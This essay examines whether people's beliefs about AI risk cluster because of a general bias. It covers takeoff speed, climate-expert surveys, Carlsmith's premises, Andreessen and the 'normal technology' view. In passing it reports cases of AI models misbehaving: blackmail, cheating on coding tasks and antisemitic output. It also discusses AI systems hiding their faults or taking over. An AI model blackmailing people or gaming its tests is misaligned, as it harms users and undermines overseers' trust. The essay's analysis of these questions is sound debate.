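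Ajeya Cotra proposes a narrower common cause on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She thinks disagreement about the speed of takeoff causes many other disagreements, and she gives a separate mechanism for each. If takeoff is fast enough to turn a six-month lead in AI into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the first country to build AGI can probably impose its will on the rest. If misaligned systems can easily create a plague and computers that maintain themselves, they could kill everyone and survive without us. And slowing down is worthwhile if it gives people a year or two to absorb one century's worth of technology before the next arrives. A fast takeoff therefore makes these three answers likely, but it is much weaker evidence about whether values are fragile or corrigibility is hard, so someone who is also pessimistic about those still needs another reason.

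### Whether slow takeoff goes with short timelines

People who agree that two questions are connected may still disagree about the direction of the connection. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That would require systems short of AGI to already be doing a great deal of useful work, including research that would bring AGI closer.

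Heninger took Christiano to mean that someone who expects short timelines should be less inclined to expect a fast takeoff, and vice versa. Kokotajlo disagreed. He accepted that a slow takeoff would bring AGI forward if the difficulty of building it were fixed. But he thought the difficulty itself matters more, because the less training AGI takes, the sooner and more suddenly it will arrive. He also recalled Christiano saying that a takeoff before 2030 would probably be very fast, in which case he and Christiano don't disagree much.

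The invented dates in this table show how both effects can be real. In this example, a slow takeoff makes AGI arrive earlier whether AGI is easy or hard to build.

| | AGI arrives, if takeoff is fast | AGI arrives, if takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy to build | 2035 | 2032 |
| AGI is hard to build | 2055 | 2048 |

Suppose that 80% of fast takeoffs happen because AGI is easy and 80% of slow ones because it is hard. The average date for AGI is then 2039 with a fast takeoff and about 2045 with a slow one. Someone who learns only that takeoff will be fast should expect AGI earlier, even though AGI comes earlier with a slow takeoff in both rows.

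Some evidence supports Christiano's effect. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. The model's timelines are shorter when it includes the work AI does between those two points. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) shows the same effect in reverse. It forecasts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous forecast did, in significant part because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point.

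Neither result settles the overall correlation between timelines and takeoff speed. Cotra agrees with Kokotajlo that a slower takeoff probably comes with longer timelines. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite, that a slow takeoff is more likely if timelines are short. One argument for this is that an early AGI would have less spare computing power to expand into. But developers who reach AGI early will not yet have used all the computing power they could buy, so there may be more to expand into. Heninger saw no correlation among machine learning researchers between expecting human-level AI within 20 years and expecting a rapid jump to vastly smarter systems. The two effects may cancel out, or the researchers may not have thought about the connection.

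If Kokotajlo is right about the direction of the correlation, an honest person who expects AGI soon is also likely to expect a fast takeoff, so those two gloomy answers should count for less than two independent answers. If the correlation runs the other way, the pair is more surprising than two independent answers would be. Kokotajlo's account seems better than Christiano's because it includes Christiano's effect and explains why the overall correlation might still go the opposite way. But nobody in the exchange measured either effect, so it would be too generous to treat the pair as one answer.

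### Assigning the answers at random

Heninger's exercise of choosing "gloomy" or "hopeful" at random for each question tests leogao's claim that many combinations of answers aren't coherent. Suppose coin flips give hopeful answers on timelines, teaching values, corrigibility and enforcement, and gloomy answers on the other five questions. The test is whether any plausible future fits all nine answers.

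In one unusual but not absurd future, progress is slow for decades and then AGI arrives in a sudden jump in 2070. Governments control every large data centre and could enforce any rule, but they can't work out what to forbid because no system has yet done anything wrong. The leading developer uses well-tested methods to give its system good values and keep it corrigible, and the methods work. Without them, the system would have killed everyone, and even slightly wrong values would have been terrible.

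Other combinations are harder to explain. Suppose that AGI is far off, takeoff is slow, teaching values is hard, corrigibility is hard, and no simple failure comes before a catastrophic one. For many years, developers would build ever more capable systems that they could neither teach nor correct properly, yet none would go visibly wrong. This could happen if every system hid its faults, but that is a lot to assume. Sixteen of the 512 possible combinations contain these five answers.

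If alignment is hard, simple failures should be common early on, which is the hopeful answer to Heninger's sixth question. So the same premise can make two answers pessimistic and a third hopeful. Leogao's answers fit this pattern, because he expected corrigibility to be hard and said that simple failures, on some definitions, were already happening.

We can test leogao's claim by trying to write plausible stories for ten combinations drawn at random, instead of all 512. If a quarter of the combinations were incoherent, the chance of succeeding with all ten would be only about 6%, so ten successes would be fairly good evidence against the claim.

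Coherent stories for every combination of answers wouldn't prove that the questions are independent. Writing them shows whether one answer rules out another, which is close to Joshi's idea of commitment, but Hedden's definition also requires that one answer not make another more likely. Short timelines are coherent with either a slow or a fast takeoff, for example, but one combination could be three times as probable as the other. It helps to change one answer at a time and ask how much more or less likely the story becomes, and to have several people write the stories, because an inventive writer can make almost anything sound plausible.

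### Common causes invented afterwards

The opposite mistake is to excuse every cluster of beliefs by inventing a common cause once the answers are known. Heninger's post and the replies to it give the example of a survey of climate experts about geoengineering, which includes deliberately cooling the planet (Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger, 2019). Experts who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering than their less pessimistic colleagues. Heninger thought this was backwards and suspected that a general gloom was shaping their answers.

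A commenter named Patrice Ayme replied that the pessimistic experts were being realistic, because they saw both how bad climate change was and that no form of geoengineering would be ready in time. But the survey also suggested that experts become more favourable to geoengineering when they expect damage in their own country, which Ayme attributed to desperation. This explanation would have fitted almost any result, because it treats opposition as realism and support as desperation.

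Another commenter, Ape in the coat, thought that people were defending a favourite solution. On this view, experts who want to cut emissions see geoengineering as a competitor, and alignment researchers who want to solve the technical problem are pessimistic about regulation for the same reason. This explanation can be tested, because such people should be hopeful about their own solution, whereas people with a general factor of doom should be pessimistic about that too.

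Ape in the coat added that the reasoning needn't be faulty. The better geoengineering works, the less cutting emissions matters, so someone who thinks cutting emissions matters a lot will naturally doubt geoengineering. But how much cutting emissions matters depends partly on how well the alternatives work. Unless people have separate evidence that cutting emissions matters, they are using their conclusion to judge the evidence for it.

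A pessimist who treats a high p(doom) as the common cause makes the same mistake. A high p(doom) is also too vague to imply much. *varieties of doom* imagines someone in 1900 who puts the chance of doom from the greenhouse effect at 20% but rejects a ban on industrial machinery, a ban on owning such machines at home, and a plan to keep them all in state facilities. Rejecting these policies is compatible with the 20% estimate, which doesn't specify how the harm would happen, how soon, or what would prevent it.

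Another sign that a common cause is invented is that opponents could claim it too. Hedden considers the suggestion that liberals are united by a commitment to standing up for the little guy. He replies that conservatives would say opposing abortion stands up for the littlest guy of all. Similarly, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* uses short timelines in a hopeful argument, though "AGI is near" may sound like a premise for pessimists.

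The best check is to give the premise, without the answers, to people who don't know whose it is, including some opponents of the view, and ask them what follows from it. If most of them derive a fast takeoff from the attractor view, the connection is probably real. If they split evenly on whether narrow AI matters, the attractor view doesn't explain why a pessimist is sure that narrow AI doesn't matter.

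A premise that passes this check still needs its own support. Joshi's argument doesn't apply to libertarians or Marxists whose opinions all follow from a core principle, but he notes that they could still have accepted that principle irrationally, perhaps from a charismatic speaker. The attractor view could likewise explain most of a pessimist's answers and still be false, in which case those answers would all lose their support.

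## Pessimists whose answers all point to catastrophe

Heninger got the idea of a general factor of doom from a geoengineering survey of 723 negotiators and scientists who work on international climate policy (Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger 2019, *Climate experts’ views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change*). The more pessimistic experts were less open to geoengineering, and he had expected them to be more open to it.

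Heninger thought that instead of starting from an overall feeling, people should answer the specific questions separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then arrive at a p(doom). Since this is harder, he wouldn't be surprised if few people did it. He compared a general factor of doom to the halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person or brand seem good in other ways too. But he thought the general factor would feel less like an emotion, because people who have one can give detailed arguments for the worst or best possible future.

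### What the climate survey found

The survey supports a general factor of doom less than it first seems to. Dannenberg, in *The future of geoengineering*, writes that she and Zitzelsberger had also expected the pessimistic experts to be more open to geoengineering. They found that pattern in experts' expectations for their own countries. Experts who expected severe damage at home were 18 to 24 percentage points more likely to favour more funding for geoengineering research, other things being equal. Experts who expected severe damage worldwide were 17 or 18 points less likely to favour it. Heninger's post mentions only the worldwide result.

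General gloom should push a person's view of geoengineering in one direction, but the two kinds of pessimism here had opposite effects. The experts' expectations for their own countries also followed economic forecasts of how warming would affect incomes there, so those expectations were based at least partly on facts about each country. Mood could still explain the worldwide result.

The experts do prefer another remedy, as Ape in the coat suggested. Merk, Poenitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral hazard behaviour?*, found that every group of experts they surveyed put cutting emissions first. In *Expert perceptions of the viability and importance of solar geoengineering*, a study covering India and the United States, only 3% of climate experts supported using solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. Many experts in the 2019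 survey seem to have considered it a last resort. Of those with an opinion, 64% favoured large-scale use in a climate emergency, but only 45% thought it important to include geoengineering in current negotiations.

But a preference that nearly all experts share can't explain why the pessimists among them are more opposed to geoengineering. Perhaps the pessimists care more about cutting emissions and fear that geoengineering would distract from it, an objection that *Determining our climate policy future* finds in the literature. The 2019 data don't fit this very well. Experts who attached more importance to emissions targets and other conventional measures were also more likely to want geoengineering in the negotiations, though some of them may just rate everything as important.

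A better explanation comes from how solar geoengineering works. As Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger explain, the reflecting particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within about a year, so somebody must keep replacing them, and an abrupt stop would put immense stress on the climate. An expert who doubts that governments will keep their promises on emissions has good reason to doubt that they would keep replacing the particles for decades. An expert who thinks the climate is easily disrupted will expect severe damage from warming and also fear the side effects of geoengineering. Nobody asked the experts whether they reasoned like this, but if they did, their answers would be reasonable even if they weren't pessimistic in general.

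### How little evidence there is about AI

Heninger said he had no good evidence about AI, only a "vague impression" that many people's answers to his nine questions are correlated. He spot-checked three pairs of questions in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and none of the pairs looked correlated. One pair compared the chance of human-level AI within ten years with the chance that humanity loses control of such AI and dies out. He wasn't sure whether the researchers had several detailed models or didn't "even have a simple model", and he doubted that the survey was relevant to AI safety researchers, who are a different group.

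He also mentioned a graph of answers to two questions, which seemed to show some correlation and a split between very high and very low estimates. It came with a warning that it was full of "huge outrageous errors", and he put little weight on it. The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, roughly the right group, has since tested one connection and found a weak correlation between expecting AGI soon and expecting disaster.

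Heninger's proposals for further tests are more useful than his evidence. He suggested asking climate experts several questions with no obvious connection, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with one degree of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. Correlated answers would be hard to explain without a gloomy temperament. He also wanted to know whether people who are gloomy about one field are gloomy about others, and thought public health would be a good place to look. A belief that AGI is easy to build could make someone pessimistic about both timelines and takeoff but gives them no reason to be pessimistic about malaria, whereas a gloomy temperament might affect all three.

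### Arguments that people find and pass on selectively

Someone with an even temperament could reach only gloomy answers if most of the arguments they hear lean that way. In the case of AI risk, the forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that people selectively find and spread the arguments for doom.

Suppose there are 20 decent arguments on each side, all equally strong, so that the true odds of catastrophe are even. People who worry about AI look hard for pessimistic arguments and share 16 of them. Hardly anyone looks for the hopeful ones, so only four circulate. If each argument shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 towards its own side, an honest reader who starts at even odds and hears the 20 arguments in circulation will finish at about 130 to 1 in favour of catastrophe. The reader has weighed each argument correctly but forgotten that they are not a fair sample. To correct for this, the reader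 could ask how many good pessimistic arguments would have turned up even if catastrophe were unlikely.

Drawing on an essay by another blogger, 1a3orn, SE Gyges argues in *Against doom and pause AI* that people believe in inevitable doom more because it is a "compelling meme" than because of any particular argument. Gyges's evidence is that pessimists haven't changed their opinions as AI has changed. Before 2022 they often worried that an AI in somebody's basement would rapidly improve itself beyond anyone's control. The most advanced systems now need so much computing power and electricity that perhaps five companies can build them. Gyges thinks anyone who worried partly because of the basement scenario should now worry less.

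If pessimists did rely on that scenario, the charge of poor propagation is fair. One commenter answered that events now look likely to unfold more like *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race ahead without understanding how to align their systems, which still ends in catastrophe if the race continues. That may be true, but a pessimist whose p(doom) hasn't moved should be able to explain why the new danger is as large as the one it replaced.

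Selection can also favour optimists. Gyges's post is largely a reading list of works Gyges believes are correct, and companies that sell AI have their own reasons to spread hopeful arguments. Sempere's point is a good reason to look for the missing arguments, but we can't infer from it how good they will be.

### Treating every pressure as overwhelming

A habit of reasoning could have the same effect as a biased supply of arguments. The researcher Katja Grace has complained that people who worry about AI notice some force that pushes towards catastrophe and then treat it as overwhelming, however weak it might be. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives several examples. Companies have an economic reason to build systems that pursue goals, because such systems need less direction. But we can't say whether that pressure is strong enough to produce dangerous systems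 without investigating how strong it is and how goal-directed a system would have to be to be dangerous. Buyers may also prefer a system that sticks to its role, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. AI can also help to build better AI, but technology has long helped to improve technology, and a feedback loop can be slow.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds*, Grace said it is easy to notice one effect and forget to ask what else is going on. For example, there are a great many cows because people like to eat them. Someone who considered only that animals with long-term goals are more likely to survive would expect to see mostly animals with such goals.

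Most of the nine questions involve at least one factor that favors a pessimistic answer. Someone who stops after finding one factor on their own side could give nine pessimistic answers or nine optimistic ones. A good check is to ask, for each answer, what the strongest opposing factor is and why other factors outweigh it.

Grace also applies the pessimists' argument to corporations. A corporation pursues goals, can do far more than any individual, and doesn't have exactly human values, yet we don't usually think that corporations will end humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors. A pessimist can answer that a superhuman AI would be much more capable than a corporation and care much less about people. That may well be right, but the answer depends on how large those differences are, so it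 needs the sort of evidence Grace is asking for.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that Grace's objections either have answers in existing work or disappear with a slight change to the argument. Repairing an argument is reasonable, and would be suspicious only if the repairs never affected the conclusion, since a weaker premise should sometimes lower p(doom).

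### Whether the pessimists' case fits any evidence

In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work in the economy, accused Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two leading pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of holding a theory that nothing could disprove. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises the pair's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods would give a superhuman AI preferences very unlike ours, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of acting on them.

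Barnett and colleagues object that a theory is credible only if it also makes testable predictions about weaker systems. They say Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee how easily developers could make language models behave in a friendly way, then claimed their theory had always been compatible with this.

The passages that Barnett and colleagues quote only partly support the charge. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems, including Claude Opus 4's blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks, and the antisemitism of Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". They say one would expect this list if AI systems have alien drives, but not if it were easy to make them nice. So they name a rival theory and point to observations that favour their own. A theory that fitted all evidence equally well couldn't gain support in this way.

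They treat good behaviour differently, calling language models "noisy" sources of evidence because developers train a chatbot repeatedly until it says it is friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone.

It can be reasonable to learn more from bad behaviour than from good. Suppose an AI with alien drives would behave well in 95% of conversations, and an AI with good values would do so in 99%. A bad conversation is five times as likely from the first AI, so it multiplies the odds of alien drives by five. A good conversation lowers those odds by only about 4%, but these reductions add up. About 39 good conversations would cancel one bad one, and an unbroken run of 100 good ones would divide the odds by about 60.

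Yudkowsky and Soares can resist that conclusion only if the good conversations don't count as separate pieces of evidence. That is a reasonable position, because all conversations with a given chatbot come from one training process. Their six examples are more independent of one another, because they come from several systems and companies. But the list leaves out how rare such behaviour is. Millions of people use AI every day, so one could probably find six kinds of bad behaviour whichever theory is true.

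Barnett and colleagues also argue that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, that people rarely or never catch them doing so, and that all six behaviours look more human than alien. Here they are criticising the theory for making bad predictions, not for making none.

The charge fits better for the most important test. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can test their ideas only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do it. If so, success with weaker systems can never settle the matter. Barnett and colleagues doubt the break will be so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off like a tool but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and correct them. The two sides could make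 their disagreement testable by writing down what they expect during that stage. A pessimist should be able to name some behaviour that would lower their p(doom), and say roughly by how much.

### When catastrophe requires several conditions

Pessimists have a good answer to the complaint that they all agree with one another. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out an argument with six premises. If catastrophe can happen only when all six are true, nobody can think it likely while rejecting one of them. Each premise would need a probability of about 89% on average, given the ones before it, for a p(doom) of 50%, and about 98% for a p(doom) of 90%. Any group selected for having a high p(doom) from this argument will therefore agree on all six premises.

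Pessimists' answers all point to catastrophe because people are counted as pessimists only if they reach that conclusion. Suppose catastrophe requires three independent conditions, and half of a group of 800 people accept each one. About 100 people will accept all three. If we call those 100 the pessimists, their answers will agree perfectly, even though nobody is biased. In the whole group of 800, people who accept one condition are no more likely than the rest to accept another.

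The remedy is to look for correlations among people we didn't choose for their p(doom). Heninger's machine learning researchers were closer to such a sample than a group of pessimists would be, and he saw no correlation among them. This is slight evidence against a general factor of doom, at least in that group.

*Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments* shows how a person can responsibly hold beliefs that all point to catastrophe. Its author thinks it likely that superhuman AI will pursue goals, that the goals will be bad, and that the AI will be able to overpower humanity. Changing their mind about any of these would change their overall view, so they went through Grace's objections to each one.

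This reply covers only the questions that catastrophe depends on. An AI could destroy humanity in 2090 instead of 2030, so a high p(doom) doesn't require short timelines. If pessimists also agree about timelines, or about how much narrow AI matters, that agreement needs another explanation.

### When there are many routes to catastrophe

Other pessimists say that catastrophe doesn't depend on any single chain of events. AI Impacts lists several separate arguments for existential risk, one of which doesn't require a misaligned AI. In that argument, AI gives some people the power to create a future that they want but most other people would consider a catastrophe. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* favors assuming as little as possible about where the risk comes from, and says that many arguments about extinction assume far too much.

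With many routes, a person can have a high p(doom) and still give several hopeful answers. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each give a total risk of about 67%. Someone who decided that two of them were harmless would still be left with 49%. (Real routes are less independent than this, since most of them become unlikely if AI never gets very powerful.)

If catastrophe could come by many routes, uniform gloom is harder to explain. A pessimist could then be hopeful about some routes and still expect catastrophe, so we should expect at least a few hopeful answers. Uniform gloom makes more sense if catastrophe requires every condition to hold, because a pessimist then has to give a gloomy answer about each one. A pessimist can't use both replies for the same set of questions.

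The many-routes view also implies that p(doom) should fall when a route closes. In the example above, losing one route lowers the total from 67% to 59%. According to *varieties of doom*, people who stop believing in one kind of catastrophe often just move their anxiety to another. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* may be an example. It finds the arguments on both sides bad, including the book's argument about evolution, but concludes that the pessimists are probably right anyway. This could be a sensible judgement that some route will remain open, or it could reflect a general factor of doom. To tell which, we would need to know which routes the author has ruled out and whether ruling them out changed the total.

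### Pessimists who would prefer to be wrong

Many pessimists like technology. They often expect a well-aligned AI to cure diseases and make everyone richer, so they have a motive to believe the optimists. Barnett and colleagues note that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour enhancing human intelligence, which would be odd for people who disliked technology in general.

Yudkowsky's history is a better example. In a comment on the Mechanize essay, he recalled that MIRI's main financial supporter had originally backed it to push ahead with making AI more capable. In 2001 he realised that alignment might be a problem and told the supporter. In the early 2020s he no longer expected technical work on alignment to finish in time, so he changed MIRI's mission again, shifting it towards warning the public.

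This is good evidence against wishful thinking, at least in 2001, but weaker evidence against other biases. People can favour an answer because they have defended it for years, their friends believe it, or they are frightened, even if they don't want it to be true. Both of Yudkowsky's changes of mind also made him more pessimistic. An honest person could easily make two such changes as the evidence came in, but so could someone who takes bad news more seriously than good. A change towards optimism would be stronger evidence against bias.

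### A conclusion that is older than modern AI

As early as the nineteenth century, people worried that machines would displace humanity, and Yudkowsky was warning about AI well before language models existed. Critics conclude that the technical arguments came later and so can't be the real reason for the belief.

A conclusion can start as an intuition and later be well supported. King James I of England called smoking dangerous to the lungs in 1604, and medical research later confirmed it. This agreement doesn't discredit the research, because the researchers who studied smokers could have found that he was wrong. Agreement between intuition and analysis is useful evidence as long as the analysis could have come out differently.

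The strength of the early belief also matters. The thought that something smarter than us might displace us is reason to take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but isn't enough to make it probable. Someone who would have said 5% before modern AI and says 90% today must have seen evidence about 170 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, and should be able to describe it. But if they would have said 90% all along, they can't present the details of modern training methods as their main reason.

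We can ask a pessimist what they would have said about AI risk in 2000, and which developments have changed their view since. The answer is more reassuring if their view has shifted in both directions. For example, they might say they became more hopeful because language models pick up human values fairly well, and more worried because AI is being trained to pursue goals over long periods.

### A pessimist who thinks alignment is solvable

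Some pessimists are hopeful about parts of the problem. Another commenter on Gyges's post feared that "we could solve alignment, but in the current race condition, we will not." The commenter was hopeful about the technical problem but gloomy about the companies competing to build AI. Someone who answered every question from a general sense of doom would be unlikely to separate the two.

This commenter can be hopeful about alignment without lowering their p(doom), though, because they expect the race to lead to catastrophe anyway. We can test whether the optimism matters by asking what their p(doom) would be if the race ended tomorrow. If it would fall from 80% to 20%, they mean what they say about alignment. If it would stay near 80%, their optimism has no effect on their conclusion.

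Grace's optimism plainly affects her estimate of the risk. She told the podcast Hear This Idea that she is most hopeful about the goals of AI systems, which she thinks could reasonably turn out not to be terrible. When she last worked out the chance of AI destroying the world, she got about 19%, which she still considered pretty bad.

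## Optimists whose answers all point to safety

An overall feeling about AI can be hopeful or gloomy, so optimists should face the same test as pessimists. Marc Andreessen, who helped write the early web browser Mosaic and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the obvious first case. His views also matter politically, because the firm and its founders are the largest disclosed donors in the current American election cycle, according to a New York Times finding cited in Spider's Web's Polish profile *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026).

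### Andreessen's list of risks

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) discusses five common fears about AI. He rejects four, accepts the fifth, and adds a sixth that he considers the greatest risk.

| Risk | Does he accept it? | Main reason | What he would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | No | AI is code that people own and control, and it has no goals because it isn't alive | Nothing |
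| AI ruins society with hate speech and misinformation | No | Limits on harmful output grow into general censorship | Leave AI's output mostly unrestricted |
| AI takes all the jobs | No | Higher productivity lowers prices, and people spend the savings on things that create new jobs | Let AI spread through the economy |
| AI causes crippling inequality | No | Owners of a technology earn most by selling it to everyone | Let AI into housing, education and health care |
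| AI helps bad people do bad things | Yes | Any tool can do harm | Enforce existing laws and use AI for defence |
| China wins global dominance in AI | Yes | Its government wants AI for controlling people | Develop AI in the West as fast as possible |

More AI is Andreessen's main remedy for inequality and for China, but not for every risk he discusses. It is also a large part of his remedy for misuse, along with the police and courts. He suggests cryptographic signatures against fake videos, so that people can prove a recording is real. He offers no remedy for extinction because he denies the danger.

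Counting his answers reveals little, because an honest person who was equally likely to accept or reject each of the five common fears would reject at least four of them 19% of the time. With China included, the chance of at least four rejections out of six is 34%.

Andreessen's answers also have a plausible common cause, the premise that AI is a tool like earlier tools. Tools don't want anything, they haven't abolished work so far, and their makers usually try to sell them to as many people as possible. Criminals use them too, so the premise also predicts his main exception. It doesn't explain his answer about misinformation, where he argues mostly that censorship would be worse. That could be true even if misinformation did a great deal of damage.

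The policy he recommends is more suspicious than his answers about risk. He argues that building AI as fast as possible is best for wages, equality, protection against criminals and competition with China. He also expects AI to reduce deaths in war and make the world "warmer and nicer". This closely resembles Oliver's claim that the opera is best for both the arts and human welfare.

We would expect slower development to have at least one advantage, and reducing misuse is a likely candidate. Andreessen accepts that AI will help terrorists, and he wants people to build new defences, which takes time. His position would be more believable if he admitted that speed makes this problem worse. He could still favour speed overall, because he thinks that stopping AI would require a totalitarian world government and that China would carry on regardless.

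### His position in 2025 and 2026

Andreessen has not become noticeably more worried since. In 2026 his firm re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast conversation in which he defends the essay. According to Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*, he said in spring 2026 that stories about AI job losses were "all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom". In May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that programmers would each oversee thousands of bots that never get sick or file complaints with human resources, and that the same change would soon reach writing, medicine and law.

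uncutnews.ch's *Mr. „Tech-Optimist“ Marc Andreessen nennt Ängste vor KI-Arbeitsplatzverlusten „alles Fake“* quotes Andreessen as saying in January 2025 that if AI made wages collapse, productivity would soar and prices would fall almost to zero. This German repost is critical of him and a weak source, but it is the best available for his view in 2025. The 2023 essay contains a similar argument that if machines replaced all existing labour, the result would be a material utopia.

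So Andreessen would count both rising and collapsing wages as good news. He could be right about both, but whether collapsing wages are good for workers depends on how far prices fall. If wages fall by 90% and prices by 95%, a worker can buy twice as much as before. If prices fall by only 80%, the worker can buy half as much, and someone who loses their job and owns nothing may not be able to buy anything. Andreessen needs a reason to expect prices to fall further than wages. We could also ask what changes in jobs and wages would convince him that AI had made workers worse off.

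### Assuming the same AI for benefits and dangers

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs annotated Andreessen's essay, and his main complaint is that its description of AI keeps changing. Andreessen's list of benefits includes an "infinitely knowledgeable" and infinitely compassionate AI tutor for every child, and AI that helps people cure all diseases and travel to the stars. But he describes AI as just code, no more likely to come alive than a toaster, when he discusses whether it might kill everyone. Jacobs himself doesn't think there is any plausible way for AI to do that.

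His complaint suggests checking for consistency by estimating how capable AI will be by some date and using that same estimate to assess both its benefits and its dangers.

Suppose an optimist gives a 40% chance that AI will far surpass human scientists by 2045, and expects it to cure most diseases if it does. The optimist also thinks AI that capable would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply an 8% risk of catastrophe from such AI. But when discussing danger, the optimist puts the chance of such AI at only 1%, which makes the risk 0.2%. The optimist has reduced the risk by a factor of 40 without giving any argument about safety.

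Andreessen can partly answer Jacobs, because he dismisses extinction on the grounds that AI has no goals, not that it is weak. A system could know enough biology to cure cancer and still do nothing until somebody asked it a question. Taking over the world would require more than ability, because the system would also have to pursue some aim persistently.

This answer doesn't work for all the benefits he describes. A bot that works through a long programming job and fixes its own mistakes is pursuing an objective, whether or not it wants anything in the way an animal does. Most arguments for catastrophe require only that an AI pursue an objective. If Andreessen counts the benefits of thousands of these bots, he also has to explain why their objectives will stay harmless.

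An optimist can reasonably assume that AI will be capable enough to provide a benefit but not to pose a danger if the benefit requires less ability. A program that predicts protein shapes can help cure diseases even if it can't make plans, persuade anyone or break into a computer. But an optimist who relies on such programs should count only the benefits they can deliver, which probably don't include interstellar travel.

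Pessimists can make the reverse mistake by assuming that AI will be strong enough to defeat humanity but useless for making AI safe. To defeat humanity, an AI would probably need to be very good at science, planning and computer security, all of which would help with alignment research. Andreessen similarly argues that the abilities that make AI dangerous in the hands of criminals also make it useful to the people trying to stop them.

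Suppose a pessimist thinks alignment needs another 20 years of research at the present speed. They also expect AI to make research on more powerful systems ten times as fast, so that dangerous AI arrives in five years. If AI made alignment research five times as fast, the 20 years of work would take only four. The pessimist needs a reason to expect a large speed-up in one field and none in the other.

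There are some good reasons to doubt that AI will help much with alignment research. People can fairly easily check whether a new system scores better on a test, but they may not be able to tell a sound alignment method from one that only looks sound. They might also be unable to trust research by a system whose goals they already doubt. If takeoff is fast, systems good enough to help might appear only weeks before dangerous ones. But a pessimist who expects a slow takeoff can't use that last reason, and the worry about trust is weaker for systems that aren't capable enough to deceive their users.

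Equally good AI may not give attackers and defenders equally good results. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each attack, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds. Andreessen says there is "no question" that a world full of AI will be much safer than today's. To know that, he would need to know how capable the defenders' AI will be, how many attacks to expect, and how much damage one successful attack could do.

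### One premise about slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more careful optimists. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Researchers may invent better methods quickly, but companies still have to turn these into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades.

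Several hopeful answers follow from this premise: AI's effects won't be sudden, companies will have time to notice failures before they depend on a system, and governments will have time to respond. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when researchers develop it, which gives people many opportunities to intervene before serious harm occurs.

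They also pass the consistency check. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan says bottlenecks will delay AI's effects "both good and bad". He expects hospitals to take decades to make full use of AI, so he doesn't expect it to cure all diseases in the next few years.

But slow adoption can't support all of their reassuring conclusions. It gives no reason to think that a powerful system would be corrigible, or that an AI with slightly wrong values would be harmless. They need other premises for those conclusions, such as their view that superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is incoherent. Slow adoption also offers little protection against a system that causes serious harm while its developers are still testing it, or against criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval or a year of staff training before using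 AI.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that gradual effects do not show that AI is normal, because the effects might be gradual only at first. Its author still thinks some of the policy conclusions may be right, but for the opposite reason, that slowing the development of defences would be especially dangerous because AI is not normal. People can therefore reach similar policies without the premise that AI is normal technology, so agreement on the policies is poor evidence for the premise.

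Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their thesis as "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. Nearly everyone can accept that inventions take time to affect society, but a pessimist can still think that the time will be too short, or that the most dangerous systems will cause harm before anyone adopts them. To show that drastic measures against superintelligence are unnecessary, Narayanan and Kapoor need their stronger claims about decades-long timelines and human control, which pessimists dispute.

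However, they do expect AI to have downsides like those of earlier technologies, including inequality. In the 2025 guide they point to harm from chatbots that flatter their users, and say nobody knows what AI's social effects will be over the next three to five years. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and job displacement. General hopefulness is therefore less likely to explain all their answers than if they had dismissed every concern.

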